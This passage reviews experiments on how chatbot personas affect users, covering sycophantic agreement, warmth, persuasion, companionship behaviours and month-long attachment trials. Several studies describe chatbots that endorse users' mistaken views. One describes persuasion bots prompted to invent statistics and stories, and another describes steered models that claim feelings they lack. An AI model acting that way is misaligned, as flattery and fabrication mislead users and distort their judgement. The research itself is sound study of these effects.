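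For the live chats, Cheng and colleagues checked that the agreeing version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so the default was again closer to the agreeing version. The disagreeing version was less like anything a company would sell, because it was told to find fault with users whatever they had done.

The instruction to find fault also limits what the live experiment can show about errors of judgement. In the imagined quarrels, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think that participants who felt in the right were mistaken. Nobody independently judged the participants' own quarrels, and some participants may have done nothing wrong, in which case the agreeing chatbot gave them the better answer. The live experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's verdict changes how people see a real conflict, but weaker evidence that agreement made their view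 less accurate.

### Tone without agreement

A sympathetic reply usually has both a warm tone and a favourable verdict, so an experimenter has to vary them separately to learn which one matters. Cheng and colleagues did this in the experiment with 804 participants. They had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to sound like a close friend while keeping the content, so the agreeing and disagreeing replies each had a plain and a friendly version.

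The friendly tone had no significant effect on how far participants felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship, and it didn't significantly change the effect of agreement on either rating. The only difference tone made was that agreement raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the tone was friendly (interaction effect −0.57, 95% confidence interval −1.14 to 0.00). Since the interval reaches zero, this result could easily disappear in a repeat of the experiment. The live chats did not vary tone.

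Cheng and colleagues infer that making a chatbot sound less friendly is unlikely to protect its users. This follows if the developer can change the tone without changing the verdicts, but the two may change together. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to sound warmer also made them agree more often with users' wrong beliefs. A warmer default could therefore distort users' judgement by agreeing with them more, even if friendly wording alone has no effect. An experiment with scripted replies can't detect this, because its verdicts are fixed in advance.

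### Why ratings of trust do not measure over-trust

Participants who rate a chatbot as capable and dependable may be right, so a test of over-trust needs advice that the researchers know is wrong. The quarrels don't suit such a test well. Cheng and colleagues also measured trust only by questionnaire.

A test of trust also needs to include correct advice, because the share of wrong answers that users accept doesn't show how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose users accept 60% of a chatbot's wrong answers. If they also accept 60% of its right answers, they can't tell the two apart. If they accept 95% of its right answers, they often can, but they still accept too many wrong ones.

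Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use for yes-or-no judgements, separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong from the general readiness to accept advice. Let H be the share of right advice that users accept and F the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

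d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination, which is how well users tell right advice from wrong. It is zero when they accept both equally often. The second, c, measures caution, and a more negative value means users accept advice more readily, whether it is right or wrong. The calculation assumes that how convincing advice seems follows a bell curve, with the same spread for right and wrong advice.

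Take two invented personas that give the same advice in different ways:

| Persona | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| B | 80% | 43% | 0.84 | −0.18 | 1.02 | −0.33 |

Persona A makes people more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. Its users and B's tell right advice from wrong about equally well, as their d′ values show. A study that gave only wrong advice would find that A's users accept 60% of it and B's users 43%, and might mistakenly conclude that A makes people worse at spotting errors.

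How much harm this does depends on how often the chatbot is right. A's users accept 90% of right advice and reject 40% of wrong advice, so if half the advice is wrong, they respond correctly 65% of the time, compared with 68.5% for B's users. If 90% of the advice is right, A's users respond correctly 85% of the time and B's users about 78%. The two groups do equally well when about 63% of the advice is right. These figures treat accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice as equally bad, which they often are not. For example, accepting a wrong dose of medicine is worse than wasting five minutes checking a right one.

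For the participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments, the same calculation gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about −1.2. They were worse at telling good advice from bad than the users of either invented persona, and more willing to accept advice.

### Warm answers, right and wrong

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested the effect of warmth with the necessary mix of right and wrong answers. They recruited 231 people online and kept 199 after removing careless responses. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions with help from either a neutral or a warm chatbot. The chatbot's answer appeared on the page with each question, and was right for three questions and wrong for three. One question was about the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the wrong version of the chatbot's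 answer was Asian elephants.

The warm chatbot rewrote the neutral chatbot's answers and kept the facts the same. It added emojis and emotional words, opened with "Amazing question!" and ended by offering to explore the topic further. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions or look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

Participants accepted wrong answers more often from the warm chatbot than from the neutral one. Warmth roughly doubled the odds (estimated effect 0.72 in log-odds, p = .030), so someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. Yazan and colleagues take this as evidence that warmth increases over-reliance, and stress that the effect was significant only for wrong answers.

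However, the estimate for right answers was nearly the same, at 0.66 (p = .057). The two p-values fall just either side of the usual .05 threshold, but this doesn't mean that the effects differ. The researchers would have to test the interaction between warmth and correctness to show that warmth matters more when the chatbot is wrong, and they report separate estimates instead. The numbers look more like personas A and B, with warmth making people readier to accept any answer. Even that is uncertain, because the effect on all answers together, 0.47, was not significant (p = .077).

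The estimates also adjust for ratings that participants gave after seeing the answers, including how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot. Warmth could have influenced those ratings, in which case adjusting for them could hide or distort part of the effect of warmth.

Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions participants got right. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth also had no significant effect on whether participants checked the chatbot's answers. Checking was mostly habitual, with 82 participants visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none.

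In this experiment, people who reported more trust in chatbots generally did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. They were more likely to accept its answers whether or not those were correct, so higher trust ratings came with more over-trust.

The neutral chatbot was fairly close to the default persona of a released chatbot. The team told GPT-4.1 to answer briefly and give links, but gave it no instructions about its manner because they found its usual manner neutral enough on factual questions. Participants still gave it an average warmth rating of 4.78, above the middle of the scale, compared with 5.66 for the warm version. The experiment therefore shows what might happen if a developer made an already friendly default friendlier. Testing whether the default's existing warmth increases over-trust would have required a colder version.

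### When a change of manner lowers trust

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested three persona traits other than friendliness. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, which made eight personalities in all. The chatbots, all built on GPT-4o, spent three minutes trying to persuade people to support an invented wildlife charity. The 360 participants, who lived in the EU or the UK and had given to charity before, then decided how much of a hypothetical €10 to donate.

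Neither trust (p = .06) nor donations (p = .07) differed significantly across the eight personalities, but Genç and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed small ones. When they combined the groups to look at one trait at a time, a pessimistic manner lowered trust by 0.22 points (p = .02) and perceived competence by 0.37 points, while a rational manner raised perceived competence by 0.36 points.

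Participants who trusted their chatbot more also gave more, by about €0.97 per point of trust. Yet the pessimistic chatbots, which people trusted less, raised slightly more money, a difference of borderline significance. So a persona can lower trust ratings without making people less willing to do what the chatbot asks. Pessimism also left people in a noticeably worse mood, and Genç and colleagues worry that designers could use this to put pressure on people.

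In a separate check with 193 people, 89% correctly identified whether the chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, but only 59% could tell whether it was authoritative or submissive. When the chatbot was both optimistic and submissive, only about a quarter recognised it as submissive. The experiment may therefore have found no effect of authority on trust simply because participants didn't notice how authoritative the chatbot was.

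All eight personalities were custom configurations, and the experiment did not include GPT-4o without a personality prompt for comparison. The default is probably closer to the optimistic chatbots than to the pessimistic ones, which were told never to mention hope. The donations also cannot measure over-trust, because the prompts told every chatbot to make up realistic statistics or stories, so there was no truthful chatbot that participants would have been right to believe.

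In a much larger set of conversations, companion-like behaviour lowered trust. For *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write both sides of 2,240 short conversations. In most of them, the chatbot was told to show one of 13 companionship behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings or claiming to have emotions or a relationship with the user. In others it was told to dismiss the user or to point out that it was an AI, and in a control set it had no such instructions. People then read the conversations and rated the chatbot.

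In a US sample of 628 people, companionship behaviour reduced liking (an effect of −0.08) and cognitive trust (−0.13), the willingness to rely on the chatbot for information. Its effects on perceived humanlikeness and affective trust, or emotional closeness, were also negative but not quite significant. In a second study of 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria, companionship behaviour reduced all four ratings by small but significant amounts.

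The pooled result hides large differences between the 13 behaviours. Claims of a relationship with the user had the most negative effect, as when the chatbot begins a factual answer with "Well, my darling". Readers may have disliked this because it was out of place, so the result is weak evidence about a moderately friendly tone. Among the colder behaviours, dismissing the user lowered liking and both kinds of trust, and reminding the user that the chatbot was an AI lowered liking and cognitive trust in the US sample. These findings are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues, whose participants liked a moderately friendly chatbot best.

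The control conversations are the closest to Gemini's default, although the prompts forced them to be unusually short. They still included companionship behaviour. An automated judge found validation in 57% of the conversations where the instructions had not asked for it, so the study's test of validation compares a chatbot that often validates users unprompted with one that nearly always does.

The raters read a stranger's conversation with a chatbot instead of talking to it themselves, and an endearment that looks absurd in a transcript may feel different to the person who receives it. In the US sample, women rated the companion-like chatbots lower on all four measures, while men's ratings were not significantly lower on any. People who have chosen a companion app may react differently from either group.

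Warmth had no consistent effect on trust across these experiments, whereas agreement raised it in all three experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Tasks and scales differ between studies, so their first experiment offers a fairer comparison, because it varied both agreement and tone among the same participants and used the same questions. Agreement increased trust in the adviser's competence by 0.47 points and in its integrity by 0.61, while the friendly tone had no significant effect of its own on either. The result comes from one research team and four quarrels, and agreeing and disagreeing replies probably differed more starkly than the two tones did. It still gives more reason to worry about a default persona that approves of what users do than about one that only sounds kind.

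### What a label adds

A specialised name alone could make people trust a chatbot more. Researchers can test this by labelling identical replies as coming from a "medical assistant" or a "general assistant".

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of the labels "human" and "AI" in their experiment with 801 participants. An AI system had written all the replies, but the team told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants rated the reply's quality 0.64 points higher than the others did. They also trusted the adviser more, rating its competence 0.56 points higher and its integrity 1.09 points higher, and were more willing to return. The label made no significant difference to how far participants felt they were in the right, to their willingness to repair the relationship, or to the effect of agreement on either.

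This experiment, like the earlier ones with "human" and "AI" labels, can't predict the effect of a specialist label. It does show that higher trust ratings alone would not prove that such a label causes over-trust.

Two other findings suggest how a specialist label could still matter. In the same experiment, agreement had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser more objective. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people were much less likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, if they thought the question was difficult for the chatbot. A label such as "medical assistant" might make a chatbot seem more objective, or a medical question seem easier for it. Users would then accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. This is a guess, because the researchers measured these beliefs rather than assigning them, and people who hold them may differ in other ways.

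An experiment could test the guess by showing people the same right and wrong answers under the labels "general assistant", "specialist" and "expert", and calculating d′ and c for each label. If only c changed, the label would be making people less cautious without affecting their ability to spot errors. In a real product, some of the extra trust might be justified, because a specialised chatbot may be more accurate. A label does the most harm when it makes people accept more answers from a chatbot that is no more accurate than a general one.

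### Wanting to return is not attachment

Cheng and colleagues' experiments measured trust and the stated likelihood of using the chatbot again. They did not measure emotional dependence or attachment, although the article's title says that sycophantic AI "promotes dependence". Someone may want to use a chatbot again simply because they find it useful.

A single session can't test for dependence or attachment. The live chat lasted eight rounds, and participants had no history or routine with the chatbot, so few would be likely to miss it after twenty minutes, however warm or flattering it was. Agreement might still lead to attachment over time if people who enjoy it come back, receive more of it and begin to confide in the chatbot instead of their friends. Researchers would have to follow the same people for weeks to find out whether that happens.

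## Trials lasting weeks that vary the chatbot's manner

Three teams have run randomised trials of three or four weeks in which different groups used different versions of a chatbot. One team varied the chatbot's friendliness, another its voice and the topic of conversation, and the third its readiness to agree. None of them made a released chatbot's default persona the main comparison, so readers have to work out where the default would fall among the versions tested.

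### How one model became five

Kirk and colleagues ran the largest trial, using the adjustable version of Llama-3.1-70B described earlier. Varying friendliness with a steering vector avoided the other differences that five separate models would have had, and participants could not undo it by asking for another style, as they could have with a persona prompt.

To train the vector, the team had language models write conversations in which the chatbot's next reply came in two forms, one relationship-seeking (F) and one distant (D). After quality checks, and after splitting longer conversations into separate turns, they had 16,141 examples. They then searched for a vector v that makes F more likely and D less likely when added to the model's activations. For a conversation q, let

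Δ(v) = log[P(F | q, v) / P(F | q)] − log[P(D | q, v) / P(D | q)],

where P(F | q) is the unmodified model's probability of giving reply F, and P(F | q, v) is its probability with v added. If adding v doubles the probability of F and halves that of D, Δ is log 4, or about 1.39. Training minimises the average of

−log σ(dβ · Δ(dv)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), β is a constant set at 0.1, and d is +1 or −1 at random. When d is −1, the procedure subtracts the vector and favours vectors that make the distant reply more likely. The same vector therefore works in both directions.

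The team trained 32 vectors, at different depths in two sizes of Llama, and kept one that acts at layer 31 of the larger model. The trial used λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, from cold and formal at −1 to very friendly at 1. At λ = 0, Llama kept its default manner.

In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived friendliness rose steadily with λ, while the replies stayed about equally coherent. On most standard tests of ability, the steered versions scored within 2% to 5% of the default. But as described earlier, Llama also became more sycophantic as λ rose, so some of the effects below may come from greater agreement as well as greater friendliness.

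### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a heavy smoker may crave each cigarette and enjoy few of them. Kirk and colleagues tested whether a friendly chatbot could produce a milder version of this pattern.

The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Every weekday for four weeks, participants talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes. Half discussed personal matters such as health or relationships, and the other half debated UK policy. Half of all participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. The researchers randomly assigned the version, the type of conversation and whether the chatbot had memory. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation,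 1,820 finished, and dropout did not differ between the versions.

The main results compare the average of the two friendly versions (λ = 0.5 and 1) with the average of the two distant ones (λ = −0.5 and −1), mostly on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, participants found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging. By the twentieth, this difference had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the distant versions rose by 0.19. Participants never found the friendly versions noticeably more helpful (a difference of 0.22 points).

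Wanting followed a different course. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." This separation distress was 6.04 points higher with the friendly versions. It rose in every group over the month, by about 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster with friendlier versions (p = .045). On the fitted trend, the gap between friendly and distant versions grew from a little under 5 points in the first week to a little over 7 in the last, so most of it was there within days. The general rise came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Over the month, participants also felt less and less understood by the chatbot, and this feeling declined faster with the friendlier versions.

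Kirk and colleagues also used a measure that did not rely on what people said about their feelings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time. Some 44% did so, and they had reported far more separation distress than those who left at once (65.6 against 35.9). But goodbye rates did not differ significantly between the friendly and distant versions. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately friendly version and also fairly common with the coldest, where 15.8% of people felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. The goodbyes therefore only partly support the questionnaire results.

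### One conversation against twenty

In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same pool talked to one of the five versions once and answered a final survey after a month without it. In that survey, friendliness had no detectable effect on their wish to seek AI companionship. Among people who had daily conversations for a month, the friendly versions had raised that wish by 5.83 points.

This may be because the effect needs repetition, but the two groups also differed in how recently they had used the chatbot. The daily users answered right after their last conversation, while the others answered a month after their only one. A single session might raise the wish for companionship only briefly. Comparing how many people said goodbye to the chatbot is fairer, because both studies offered the chance at the end of a session. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month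 of daily use as after one session (odds ratio 2.02). If 44% of the daily users said goodbye, about 28% of the others did. Kirk and colleagues treat this comparison as suggestive because they did not assign people to the two studies at random.

### One extra case in 23

The best-known number from the trial concerns individuals. For each participant, the team fitted one trend for liking (how engaging and likeable the chatbot was) and one for wanting (separation distress). They then sorted people by whether each trend went up or down:

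| | Wanting rises | Wanting falls |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rises | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking falls | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues say the 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less showed signals of dependency. The friendly versions made this pattern more common, with an odds ratio of 1.28 (p = .025, in a one-sided test). They calculated a "number needed to harm" of 23, meaning that for every 23 people who talked to a friendly version instead of a distant one, one more would show the pattern. The difference is about 4.3 percentage points, roughly 25% against 21%. The number needed to harm fell to 11 when they compared friendly versions having personal conversations with distant versions discussing policy.

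The result is less alarming than it sounds because the classification uses only the direction of each trend. Suppose one participant's liking for a friendly version falls from 75 to 70, while another's liking for a distant version rises from 60 to 65. If both become a little sadder about stopping, only the first counts as a possible dependency case, despite still liking the chatbot more than the second does. Liking for the friendly versions started higher and fell on average, so those versions would produce more such cases even if they had no extra effect on wanting. The figure of one in 23 is good evidence that novelty wears off faster with a friendly chatbot, but much weaker evidence that one user in 23 is becoming addicted. The trial did not measure whether anyone had lost control over their use.

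### No effect on health

Attachment to a chatbot would be less worrying if the chatbot were doing people good, so participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. The team combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Between the friendly and distant versions, emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects over four weeks.

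Friendly versions improved people's mood by 2.53 points straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. A supportive manner may not be enough to change how someone's life is going. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reproduces the abstract of a two-week trial with 296 new university students. The trial's chatbot, Sam, had a supportive manner based on relationship science, but texting it helped less than texting another student. The averages could also hide harm to a few people. Kirk and colleagues sampled the general population, and point out that reports of mental health crises involve users who were already vulnerable.

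### Manner compared with topic

The trial also compares the effect of the persona with that of what people talk about. The table gives average differences in points over the month, except for the wish for companionship, where it gives the average difference at the end of the month.

| Outcome | Friendly minus distant | Personal minus policy topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 | +0.55 (not significant) |
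| Likeable | +5.44 | +2.08 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) | −4.34 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Wish to seek AI companionship | +5.83 | +7.50 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.48 | +5.72 |

Friendliness mostly changed how people saw the chatbot, while the topic had more influence on how they used it. The topic affected reliance, meaning wanting to talk problems over with the chatbot between sessions and acting on what it said, about three times as much as the chatbot's manner did. The gap between topics widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Some of this is unsurprising, since a policy debate gives people less advice to act on. Even so, researchers comparing people who confide in a companion app with people who ask ChatGPT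 for recipes could easily mistake an effect of topic for one of persona.

After a month, people who talked to the chatbot about personal matters scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on emotional health than those who debated policy. However, they scored no lower than people who had talked to it only once, while the policy group scored higher than those people. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that personal conversations did no direct damage but took up time that could have been better used.

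Memory is a feature of the product rather than the persona, and it made little difference. It raised participants' sense that the chatbot was a friend by about 3 points and had no effect on their health or on how engaging the chatbot seemed. Even among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a friendly version were 13.2 points more inclined to think it remembered them.

Friendly versions also led participants to rate AI assistants in general as seeming 11.0 points more conscious, and made them 4.9 points more inclined to believe that such systems really are conscious, although most still doubted it. These beliefs could contribute to attachment, because someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings has an extra reason to be sad about leaving it, but the trial did not test that link.

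### Where the default falls

About 400 people talked to the default version (λ = 0), but Kirk and colleagues left it out of their main contrasts, so none of the headline figures includes it. Users could change its manner by talking to it, which made the researchers less sure that all its participants had received the same treatment. Leaving it out makes sense for a study of friendliness, but it leaves open whether the 6 points of extra separation distress arise because some versions were friendlier than the default or because others were colder.

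For example, suppose average distress is 42 and 44 for the distant versions (λ = −1 and −0.5) and 51 and 47 for the friendly ones (λ = 0.5 and 1). The distant versions then average 43 and the friendly ones 49, a contrast of 6 points whatever the default scores. If the default scores 44, it produces almost as little distress as the distant versions, and added friendliness causes the extra distress. If it scores 50, it already produces more distress than the friendly versions do on average.

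Participants' engagement, attachment, perception of the chatbot as a friend and wish for future companionship were all highest at λ = 0.5. They were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because claims of strong feeling from a machine put people off. In the scoring of 100 models described earlier, the median model released in 2025 was about as friendly as Llama at λ = 0.28. Kirk and colleagues conclude that current chatbots are closest to λ = 0.5, the setting with the greatest effect.

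That conclusion is worrying, but it depends on small differences in λ. The median model is closer to the peak at λ = 0.5 than to Llama's default at λ = 0 only if its value is above 0.25, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.39. The position of the peak is also uncertain. The trial tested only 0, 0.5 and 1 in this region, so the true maximum could lie some way to either side of 0.5.

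There are good reasons to accept part of the mapping. The same automatic grader scored Llama and the commercial models on the same 100 prompts, and human participants also perceived Llama as friendlier when λ was higher. The ranking by friendliness is probably about right. The harder step is from "this model scores the same as Llama at λ = 0.28" to "this model affects people as Llama would at λ = 0.28". There are several ways for this to fail:

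- The score adds up different behaviours. A commercial model could reach it through jokes and interest in the user, while steered Llama might reach it partly by claiming experiences it never had. The two could affect attachment differently.
- Steering changes agreement along with friendliness. A commercial model with the same friendliness score may be more or less sycophantic than Llama.
- Llama-3.1-70B is much weaker than the leading commercial models. Users may be more forgiving of warmth, or more moved by it, when the advice is better.
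- Participants could not alter the steered versions. Users of a commercial chatbot can, so some will push a default of 0.28 towards 0.5 and others will push it down.

Chatbots also vary widely around the median, since the companionship tests described earlier found large differences between developers. The median dates from 2025. If friendliness had kept rising by 0.95 points a year, with each unit of λ worth about 2.4 points, the median would rise by about 0.4 units of λ a year and would by now be past the peak. Nobody has shown that the trend continued, and developers have reasons to reverse it. The trial therefore supports the modest claim that a moderately friendly manner, of a kind that general-purpose chatbots already show by default, can produce more attachment than either a cold manner or an effusive one.

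### ChatGPT with two voices

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations, making nine groups of about 109 people.

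Only the comparison between the two voices is about persona, because they differ in manner. Text and speech differ as product features, and the conversation types differ in task. The text version is probably closest to the default that most users knew, but it differs from the engaging voice in both manner and medium, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

The team measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The first account, in March 2025, reported that participants were less lonely on average after the study, especially with the engaging voice, and that extended daily use could "reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes". Newspapers and magazines presented it as a sign that chatbots make people lonely. The more cautious revision of October 2025 found no significant effect of the assigned condition on the outcomes. Participants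 who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version of the chatbot they had.

The design made the earlier claims fragile. Every group used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether average loneliness would have fallen anyway. Some of the March findings were also small differences between conditions in how outcomes changed. For example, people with non-personal topics cut back on socialising slightly less than those with open-ended ones, with a coefficient of about 0.05. With four outcomes, nine groups and an analysis of how each effect changed with usage, a few small differences will look significant by chance.

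The link between heavy use and worse outcomes appears in both versions, but it is not an experimental result, although the trial was randomised. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, while participants chose how long to talk. Heavy users may therefore have differed from other participants in ways that also affected their outcomes. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's scores at the start, which accounts for people who were already lonely when they joined but not for changes during the month. For example, a woman whose flatmate moves out in the second week may become lonelier and so talk to ChatGPT more. She would end the study with heavy use and high loneliness even if the chatbot had helped her a little.

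"Heavy" use here is also relative to an average of about 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. The association might be stronger among people who talk to a chatbot for hours. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, by Phang, Lampe and colleagues, also reports signs of emotional dependence among the heaviest users in ordinary use. To learn whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to assign people's daily usage time at random.

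### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies, with 3,075 American adults, on how repeated flattery affects users' relationships. The three researchers who had trained models to be warmer worked on it with Cheng, Lee and others.

All the chatbots ran on a GPT-4o release from November 2024 and had the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic version had a system prompt instructing it to support the user's views. Because GPT-4o tended to approve of users without being asked, the team produced the neutral version's replies in two steps. The model wrote a reply with no instruction to take a side, then a second call to the model removed any approving language. Some studies also used a challenging version, which started with a hidden exchange in which a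 user asked the model to point out flaws in their reasoning.

The first draft of the neutral reply was close to GPT-4o's default, but participants saw it only after the approval had been removed. The default therefore lies somewhere between the neutral and sycophantic versions. Its effects relative to the neutral version are probably smaller than those of the sycophantic version, but the three-week trial can't show by how much.

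In one of the first two studies, 228 people thought of a personal problem and rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI system. In the other, 391 people discussed a problem with the sycophantic or the neutral version of the chatbot and rated the support they received. The table gives each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

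| Kind of support | Wanted more from people than from AI | Rated higher in sycophantic than neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (care and understanding) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (recognition and approval) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information and new perspectives | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

Sycophancy thus added the kinds of support that people mainly seek from friends and family, but did not noticeably add information. In a third study, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two versions and then imagined raising it with a person they trusted. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Because participants only imagined the conversation, the study can't show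 that anybody confided less in friends.

In the three-week trial, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations with the sycophantic, neutral or challenging version or used no chatbot. The conversations covered topics where approval might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions. Of the four main outcomes the team named in advance, only one differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. People in the sycophantic group still preferred friends and family to the chatbot for advice, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19, p = .034). The other three outcomes were feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and rating oneself above average.

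The finding in the paper's title comes from a measure the team had registered as exploratory. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20, p = .022). They spent as much time with other people as before, so any change was in how they felt about that time. This comparison alone doesn't establish whether flattery lowered satisfaction or the neutral chatbot raised it.

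Ibrahim and colleagues think that satisfaction fell because the chatbot raised users' expectations. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the team did not assign feelings of being understood at random. Someone who had a bad week with her friends might report both less satisfaction and a smaller gap, whatever the chatbot did.

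The team also ruled out the explanation that a flattering chatbot makes friends less pleasant to see by persuading people that those friends are in the wrong. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not lead them to blame the other person in a conflict more, or to consider that person's view less, than a conversation with the neutral version did. The short experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version. If agreement has little effect compared with neutrality, a good part of the differences they found may have come from the disagreeing chatbot making people doubt themselves. This is only a hint, because the two sets of questions were different.

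Dropout affects comparisons between chatbot users and non-users more than comparisons between chatbot versions. In the three chatbot groups, 15.7% of participants did not complete all the sessions, and this rate did not differ significantly between versions. The group without a chatbot had only two surveys to complete, and 10% did not complete both.

### When users choose the style

In the last of the five studies, 500 participants each had three short exchanges with each of the three versions, labelled Model A, B and C, and then chose the one they would most want to continue talking to. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful. Those who chose the challenging version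 more often called its advice objective.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that a menu of personalities is unlikely to be enough to protect users from sycophancy. The result supports this for a menu without labels, but a real settings page describes its options, and some users might avoid one marked "agrees with you". The study also doesn't support making flattery the default on the grounds that users want it, since 45.4% preferred a version that flattered them less. The menu did not include GPT-4o's ordinary manner, so the study can't show how many people would have kept it.

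A choice after three exchanges may also be a poor guide to what people will want later. Kirk and colleagues found that the friendly versions lost more than half of their advantage in engagement within a month, and they argue that developers who train on ratings of single conversations will overestimate how much users value friendliness. An agreeable manner may keep its advantage longer. In the three-week trial, people felt better understood by the sycophantic version as time went on and continued to find it more helpful than the neutral one.

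### Why the trials seem to disagree

The results of the three trials appear to conflict. One found more attachment, one found no effect, and one found less satisfaction with other people. Comparing the trials' designs resolves some of the conflict. The last column of the table estimates the smallest difference, in standard deviations, that a comparison of two groups of n people has an 80% chance of detecting, using the standard approximation 2.8 × √(2/n).

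| Trial | What varied | Exposure | People on each side of the main comparison | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Friendliness, along with some agreement | 20 conversations of 5–10 minutes | About 800 | 0.14 |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and topic | About 150 minutes on average | About 330 | 0.22 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreement, with the same tone | 12 conversations of at least 7 turns | About 340 | 0.21 |

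The teams adjusted for people's starting scores where they could, which makes smaller differences detectable than the last column suggests. The column is still useful for comparing the trials.

Kirk's trial and Fang's may disagree because Kirk's varied the chatbot's manner more strongly. Kirk and colleagues shifted one model well to either side of its default and prevented users from shifting it back. Fang and colleagues compared two voices of an assistant that was already friendly, a smaller but more realistic contrast. The amount of exposure does not explain the disagreement, because it was similar in both trials. Kirk's participants had twenty conversations of five to ten minutes, or 100 to 200 minutes in total, and Fang's averaged about 150 minutes.

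The trials also measured different outcomes: Kirk's main measure of attachment was one question about sadness at the end of the week, whereas Fang's questionnaires covered emotional dependence and problematic use. A person can be a little sorry to stop talking to a chatbot without needing it to cope. If answers to Kirk's question had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a guess, the 6-point effect would be about 0.2 standard deviations. Fang's trial could have missed an effect of that size, and would probably have missed the smaller one expected from two similar voices. Its null result is therefore compatible with Kirk's finding, though it suggests that ordinary changes of voice do not have large effects within a month.

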